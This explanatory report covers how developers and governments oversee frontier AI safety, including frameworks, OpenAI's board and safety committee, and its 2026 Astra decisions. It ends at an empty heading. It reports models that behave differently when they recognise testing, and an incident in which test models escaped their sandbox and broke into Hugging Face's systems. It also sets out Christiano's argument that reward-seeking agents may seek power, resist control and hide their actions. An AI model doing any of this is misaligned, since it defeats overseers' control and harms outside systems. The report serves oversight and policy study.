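# How governments and AI companies make decisions about frontier AI safety

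## The bodies that decide, and how to judge their oversight

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, called developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and mostly decide for themselves what to do about the results. Governments play a smaller role. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under the EU AI Act, and California and New York have passed their own laws.

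### Five decisions and who takes part in them

Besides deciding whether to release a model, a developer makes at least four other choices about it that bear on safety. Some of these come before release, though release gets most of the attention. The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its rule on go/no-go decisions covers development and use as well as release (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). This wider scope makes sense because a model can do harm before it is released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists theft, misuse inside the company and harmful actions by the AI system itself.

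| Decision | What the developer settles | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to start a training run, or to continue one whose model shows dangerous abilities | Safety staff, executives, sometimes the board |
| Internal deployment | Whether the company may use the model in its own work, often before any release | Safety and security staff, executives, occasionally outside evaluators |
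| Release | Whether customers or the public get the model, and with which safeguards | Safety staff, executives, a board committee, outside evaluators, government testers |
| Restricting access | Whether to limit the model to vetted users, switch off a feature or withdraw the model | Safety staff, executives, regulators |
| Reporting an incident | Whom to tell about an accident or misuse, how soon and in what detail | Safety and legal staff, executives, regulators, emergency planners |

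In this report, safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse some requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and protecting it from theft.

Most of the people in the right-hand column only advise. An executive usually makes the final decision on release. At Microsoft, the decision belongs to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist, and Amazon's senior leadership makes it after reviewing tests of the safeguards. These details come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers by a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The South Korean company Naver is an exception, since its board or the board's risk committee decides.

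Outsiders have been least involved in overseeing internal deployment, the use of a model inside a company before release. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that external checks largely did not cover the risks of this use. Two months later, METR began a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment narrows the gap somewhat, but it was a pilot covering one month and falls far short of routine inspection.

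### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers already had ordinary risk policies when they began writing these frameworks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as extra scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, where conventional methods may not be adequate.

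Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as protocols that trigger a specific response once a model reaches a predefined capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards.

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield has a rule for any model that can break into at least 5 of 20 practice networks without human help. Larkfield must keep such a model under stricter security and cannot release it until its filters stop at least 99% of the attack requests that hired testers send. Larkfield's safety staff test a half-trained model, which breaks into 7 networks, so the rule applies. The security team puts the stricter protection in place, which allows training to continue. When training ends, the hired testers find that the filters stop 94% of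 their attack requests, so Larkfield cannot release the model yet. The chief executive can give the engineers more time or, if the framework allows it, offer the model only to a few vetted security firms.

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the numbers, such as 5 networks and 99 requests, takes judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) treat a framework as a set of paired thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. They want each pair to rest on a model of how harm would come about, so that a reader can see why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable. They also want developers to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and to commit to pausing if they cannot reach the required level of protection.

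A lot also depends on how hard testers try to find out what a model can do. If Larkfield had tested a finished version that refuses to attack anything, the score might have been zero and no action would have followed, even though a thief or a clever user could have restored the ability. METR found an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks. A newer difficulty, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

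Real frameworks are seldom as precise as Larkfield's. The coding company Magic came close, with a rule that if a model scores above 50% on a public programming benchmark, the company must halt further development until it has full tests for dangerous capabilities ready. Most developers describe their thresholds in words. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk. Thresholds described in words can still change what developers do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, some because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

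The "then" part of these if-then commitments also varies. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployment. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. METR lists no conditions for halting development for Naver, Cohere, Amazon or xAI. All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision, and developers do revise them. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went from version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025 to version 3.0 in February 2026, and has issued four more versions since. METR's comparison, dated December 2025, quotes version 2.2.

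### The Seoul commitments

Companies wrote the earliest frameworks on their own initiative. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Around the time of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that everyone take the same approach, setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific measures at each.

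At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies made this a promise by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no measure could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to assign roles and resources to meet these commitments, and to share with their home governments, as appropriate, details that they could not publish.

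The text left each company to set its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate. In a separate statement meant to bring some uniformity, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The frameworks that followed still differ in how they define their tiers and how often developers must test.

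Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The deadline had passed ten months earlier, but the commitments contain no penalty for missing it. Still, METR had only three policies to examine in its original survey, in August 2024. The Seoul commitments probably account for a good part of the growth since then, although EU rules were being developed in the same period and would have pushed some developers in the same direction.

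### Who checks the people in charge

Other industries settled long ago how to divide the work of managing risk, usually with the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. Most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The IIA issued a new version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

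The scheme separates three jobs. Managers and operating teams are responsible for the risk and run the controls; at a developer, these would be the people who train the model and build its filters. Risk specialists advise, monitor and challenge those teams, which is roughly what a developer's safety staff do when they test a model and write a recommendation. Internal auditors, who do neither job, examine whether the controls and the specialists' monitoring work, and report to the board of directors. The board hears from all three groups and may also hear from outside auditors and regulators.

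Several rules protect the auditors' independence. The board, not the chief executive, hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and pays for it. The chief auditor can meet the board without management in the room. Auditors don't make management decisions or vouch for work they were recently responsible for.

Risk specialists have weaker protection. The IIA allows them to report directly to the board, but describes them as "never fully independent from management" even when they do. This matters for AI companies because nearly everyone there with "safety" in their job title is this kind of specialist, so when they object to a release, they are advising their own bosses.

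Schuett argues that developers should set up an internal audit function, mainly because it would give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and give employees somewhere to take concerns. At Larkfield, an auditor would want to know whether the testers used a version of the model without refusals, and whether the figure of 94 in 100 was reported to the chief executive unchanged. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value is limited by the auditors' ability to spot bad practices.

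Developers do buy outside checks, but narrower ones. Gomez and colleagues describe commissioned tests of particular models and certificates for information security, and find little evidence that anyone independent examines governance as a whole or compliance with safety frameworks. This is odd in one respect, because by their comparison governance audits are the cheapest kind and stay valid longest. Tests of a model become outdated as soon as users find new ways around its safeguards, whereas decision rights and committees change slowly. The EU's Code of Practice lists assurance to the board among the duties a developer must assign, but mentions internal and external auditors only "if available".

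### Four questions

An organisation chart does not show whether oversight can change a decision. Four questions come closer:

1. Who has authority to stop?
2. What written trigger obliges them to act?
3. Who outside sees the evidence?
4. What follows if the rule is ignored?

Authority to stop means the power to prevent or end something over the objections of people who want it to go ahead. A right to comment does not give someone that power. Stelling and colleagues found that published frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. A person's other responsibilities can also discourage them from using their authority. For example, an executive who has promised investors a launch date has a reason not to stop the launch.

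A trigger obliges someone to act only if its wording leaves little room for discretion. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, states that it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. NVIDIA refers to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary", which leaves open when that would be. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant steps, including pauses, in most of the frameworks. They acknowledge that this may be pragmatic while the science is so unsettled. But with such wording, an outsider cannot predict what the company will do, or say afterwards that it broke its commitment.

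The timing and detail of evidence matter more than its volume. A long report published on launch day informs the public but cannot affect the launch. Bengio and colleagues state that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models.

Consequences can come from a court, a regulator or a board that dismisses an executive, or they may be limited to bad press. California can now fine developers for breaching their own frameworks. Companies have a patchy record when only their reputation is at stake. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies kept some earlier voluntary AI commitments far better than others.

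### Formal, informal and thin

Oversight is formal when the first two questions have written answers that name who decides and give a rule for when to act. It is informal when the answers depend on meetings, personal relationships and goodwill. Either kind is thin if the overseers lack the information, staff, independence or sanctions to change a decision. The last two questions usually reveal this.

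Informal oversight can easily be weak. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The testers had expertise and an agreement but no way to enforce it.

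Formal oversight can be just as weak, as it is at Larkfield. The company's framework names the chief executive as the decider and sets a numerical trigger, but the safety staff who measured 94 in 100 report to the chief executive, nobody outside the company sees the figure, and the chief executive may amend the framework. Just before the launch, Larkfield could lower the requirement from 99 to 90, release the model and truthfully state that it had followed its policy. A board committee with its own staff and a veto would make that harder, as would a duty to publish each amendment with reasons. Without a record of changes, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise.

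METR's pilot shows that an outside evaluator can have unusually good access to evidence but no power to stop a deployment. The evaluator studied how four developers use AI agents internally, and could state that, except where its report notes otherwise, the companies had not withheld from publication anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator in that position still has to rely on the companies, or someone with authority over them, to act on its findings.

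In most cases, documents alone are not enough to judge a company's oversight, because written commitments may not reflect what companies actually do, as Stelling and colleagues caution. A developer with a vague framework may have a cautious chief executive, while one with a strict framework may have a safety team that defers to management. The better test is what a company actually decided when the safety evidence conflicted with its launch schedule.

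## OpenAI's board and its power to halt a release

At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release that the chief executive has approved, and OpenAI has promised California's attorney general in writing to keep this arrangement. This is formally a stronger check than most developers have. But the board also had strong legal powers in 2023, and when it used the strongest of them to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, he was reinstated within days.

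### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, also controlled by the nonprofit's board, to pay for larger-scale research.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, at a virtual meeting. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft, a major investor, then announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Employees revolted and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal he was reinstated, and most of the directors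 who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concern about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, told reporters that the old one had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).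 Altman rejoined the board the same day.

Several former OpenAI directors criticised Altman's honesty in court in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued over what he called a betrayal of OpenAI's original purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict did not settle whether the 2023 board had been right about Altman.

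The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for his successor or investors keep funding the company. Once Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, the directors risked running a company without its staff. They had also done little to build support beforehand. If they had first carried out a full inquiry, they might still have lost, but they would have had evidence to show people deciding whether to leave.

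The board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive is limited evidence about safety oversight, because no model release was at stake. A month's delay to one model is much easier for employees and investors to accept than the loss of their chief executive. But a board enforces its smaller powers with the threat of dismissal, and a chief executive who ignored an order to delay a model would have less to fear if the board had already tried and failed to dismiss him.

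### The October 2025 restructuring

By 2024 OpenAI wanted a more ordinary corporate structure. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit status had made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. The company first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened in OpenAI's plan to restructure. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Under state law, she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in that state. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the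 revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both officials allowed the plan to proceed in October 2025, subject to conditions.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates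 who have followed the restructuring closely.

The foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. Without them, its 26% stake would normally lose any vote in which the other shareholders united against it. The Class N shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. Not For Private Gain points out that the right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, although only the foundation could choose the replacement.

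OpenAI Group also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. Creating such shares would matter in a stock market listing. OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). By September it was planning a delay, according to Huo's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material cut in those shares' rights.

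The California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the conditions. Some concern the committee that oversees safety. The table lists the main conditions on the wider structure, and its right-hand column draws on Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review.

| Condition | Public evidence, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter, but outsiders cannot see how directors apply it |
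| Independent directors form a majority of OpenAI Group's board | Altman is the only manager on it, but the advocates count business entanglements among most directors |
| OpenAI Group gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The agreement is private, and the advocates found no staff dedicated to oversight |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly each year on progress toward the mission | No report yet, with the first due soon |
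| Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and company executives quarterly | Neither side publishes what they discuss |

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own. These terms make the memorandum much more binding than the Seoul commitments.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

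OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board. Altman was a member at first. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The following February, OpenAI (2025) reported that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that safety concerns had been resolved.

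So the committee could already hold back a model before the attorneys general got involved. The memorandum turned that internal arrangement into a promise to a law enforcer, and described the powers more exactly:

- The committee oversees and reviews safety and security practices across OpenAI, for both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security. A contract between the foundation and the company sets this out, and the attorney general must receive a copy.
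- It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee's last and most unusual power is to stop a release even after Altman approves it and the tests put the model below every threshold. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. This is valuable because a committee that could only enforce the thresholds couldn't act on risks they miss.

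The committee may halt a release, but nothing in the memorandum requires it to, however bad the test results are. The decision depends on its members' judgement.

The memorandum is also much clearer about release than about training or internal deployment. The committee's oversight extends to model development, and its approval right might let it stop a training run, depending on how the contract defines actions "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not published the contract. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not involve a release, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about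 the earlier warning signs.

The foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which is a weaker requirement than getting the state's permission. But the memorandum states that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so an attorney general could presumably argue in court that removing that power would breach the agreement.

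### Who sits on it and what they can find out

Through the first half of 2026 the foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and let the mission and commercial success advance together.

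In July, David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the foundation's board. By that count, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

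When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment in 2024, it listed Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Altman as the committee's other members, but it had not yet made the committee independent. OpenAI's current description of its structure names only the committee's chair. The committee consists of foundation directors, so any member other than Kolter and Christiano must also sit on the commercial board.

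Kolter has good access to information for an outside director. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, but he cannot vote. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. These rights only give him the information the directors have, so if managers have not told the board about a problem, he won't learn of it this way.

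A less prominent clause could fill that gap. OpenAI Group must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could send its own experts to question the safety staff and rerun their tests, but it would first need to recruit those experts. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of anyone employed to help them, although the foundation has been hiring staff to make grants.

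Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests that this may be deliberate. He described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". It makes sense to do safety research where the models are, but a committee that relies on the company for all its evidence has the problem that Schuett's proposed internal auditors were meant to solve.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

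Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked on testing frontier models for the US government at CAISI. He remains a senior adviser there but will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and, like Kolter, is a nonvoting observer on its commercial board.

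In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, Christiano wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control. He put the chance at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

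The argument behind those numbers begins with AI taking over AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months, while Christiano guesses it will take several months to several years. Each improvement in algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that the result would be superintelligent systems. Much depends on whether this feedback can overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power, and he calls the evidence on that very uncertain.

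Developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI agent for results. Christiano argues that an agent that wants reward, or something correlated with it, may have reason to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done. He believes recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical worry. If developers build superintelligence without solving the problem, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most of them could die.

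He thinks reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, developers can improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about the dangers. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Two months later Christiano was more worried. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but the increase is large. The danger he describes could arise inside the company from research it never releases, where the committee's authority is least clear.

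Christiano's arrival also bears on the attorneys general's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one foundation director besides Kolter not sit on the commercial board. He clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two foundation directors who are not on the commercial board. California's requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and a strict reader could take that to mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI's own description of the plan, in which a second director would "transition" to the foundation's board alone, fits the strict reading. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, reads the clause more loosely, and an experienced safety researcher is probably more useful to the committee than an existing director moved off the commercial board would have been.

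### What the committee is known to have done

Almost everything the public knows about the committee's use of its powers comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays many other times. He added that the committee had met no pushback.

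Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that the committee does more than read reports. Smaller delays are also what one would hope to see from a working committee, since asking for missing data is less disruptive than a public confrontation and can achieve the same thing. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concern, or whether OpenAI had been determined to launch on time, and nobody outside the company knows. A lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't mind.

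In the most prominent decision since then, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. But the announcement presented this as the company's choice, and the committee is not publicly known to have overruled Altman on anything.

### Does the overlap between the boards matter?

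Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, doubts that the structure will work as designed. She told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also thinks that outsiders can't easily judge how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little. Still, she considers the agreement better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would have mostly handed out grants. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* is more critical, describing the result as largely the status quo, with directors who mostly defer to Altman.

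Several terms of the agreement address the concern about profits. Directors may not consider shareholders' interests when making safety decisions, and those who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties. Neither the committee's chair nor Christiano sits on the commercial board. Bartlett, looking at the same terms as the critics, expected the committee to play a "pretty active role".

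The rule about shareholders is probably the weakest of these in practice, even though Not For Private Gain considers it the most important concession. Directors rarely say that they are putting profit first. One who wants to launch a risky model can sincerely argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and it would be hard to prove in court that money was the real motive. Separating the boards does more, because it gives a say to people who have no duty to the commercial company. But even they have some conflict of interest. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair observed that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. A long delay to an important model could therefore cost the foundation money that it hopes to spend on curing diseases.

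Aprill's complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. The attorneys general can see documents and ask questions that the public cannot, but their regular meetings with OpenAI are private, and the memorandum doesn't require the company to tell them when the committee asks for a delay. OpenAI could easily fix much of this. Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the contract language that gives the committee its approval right, the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and an account of when and how the committee has delayed models.

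## How OpenAI handled its Astra models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released the first model it had given its highest danger rating, held back the next version, and released another version seven weeks later. These decisions centred on Astra, its line of most capable models. OpenAI's written rules explain some of them, but executives made several that no rule required.

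### From test results to a decision

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest. It tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. A decision about a model goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model, using a version that almost never refuses a request, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
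2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or calls for stronger safeguards.
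4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model is dangerous, but the advisory group isn't bound by them. The group makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it can treat a model as dangerous before the scores prove it, or decide that a high score is misleading.

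The group has little independence. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can make decisions without it. Under the Three Lines Model, its members are risk specialists advising their own boss. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is very sensitive, which gives the group some protection from being quietly ignored. The public has no right to that summary, and although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, it does not promise to publish what the group recommended.

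### What the High and Critical ratings require

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat.

| | High | Critical |
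|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
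| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Apply strong security during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, adequate safeguards before release. Cybersecurity also calls for protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment | Apply adequate safeguards during development as well, and halt development until it has specified what those are |

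The Critical rule requires OpenAI to halt training, but only until it has specified adequate standards, and version 2 contains detailed safeguards only for High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it sixteen months later, and OpenAI rated the model under version 2.

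In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework, including manipulation and loss of control, and counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the older framework's Critical threshold. It doesn't create a new process for release decisions, and refers readers to the older framework for who makes them. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

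According to the newer document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it had. This practice mattered in August.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, which did not include Astra, were taking a cybersecurity test. They planned and carried out the attack autonomously, as Fortune (2026) reported.

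OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but did not give its exact dates.

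Executives chose to pause training even though the framework did not require it. OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High for cybersecurity, and the framework does not call for halting training after a security incident. OpenAI's account does not name the executives.

### Astra nears the Critical threshold

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests and expert assessments showed that Astra was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test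 the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Trump administration it planned to delay the release of an Astra model, and that a White House official described the delay as voluntary. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber risk.

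Axios also reported that the framework required the slowdown, which is mostly right. The framework requires extra safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will, so stricter controls were hard to avoid once the results came in. It less clearly required a full halt. OpenAI let Astra work continue where it met the new controls, and could defend this by saying that it had not confirmed the rating and was already specifying stronger standards. Outsiders can't easily assess the second argument, because the framework contains no Critical standard to compare the new controls with.

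By 18 August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. Meanwhile, staff used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to check the safeguards. Executives went further than the written rules, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

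### The 30-minute rule

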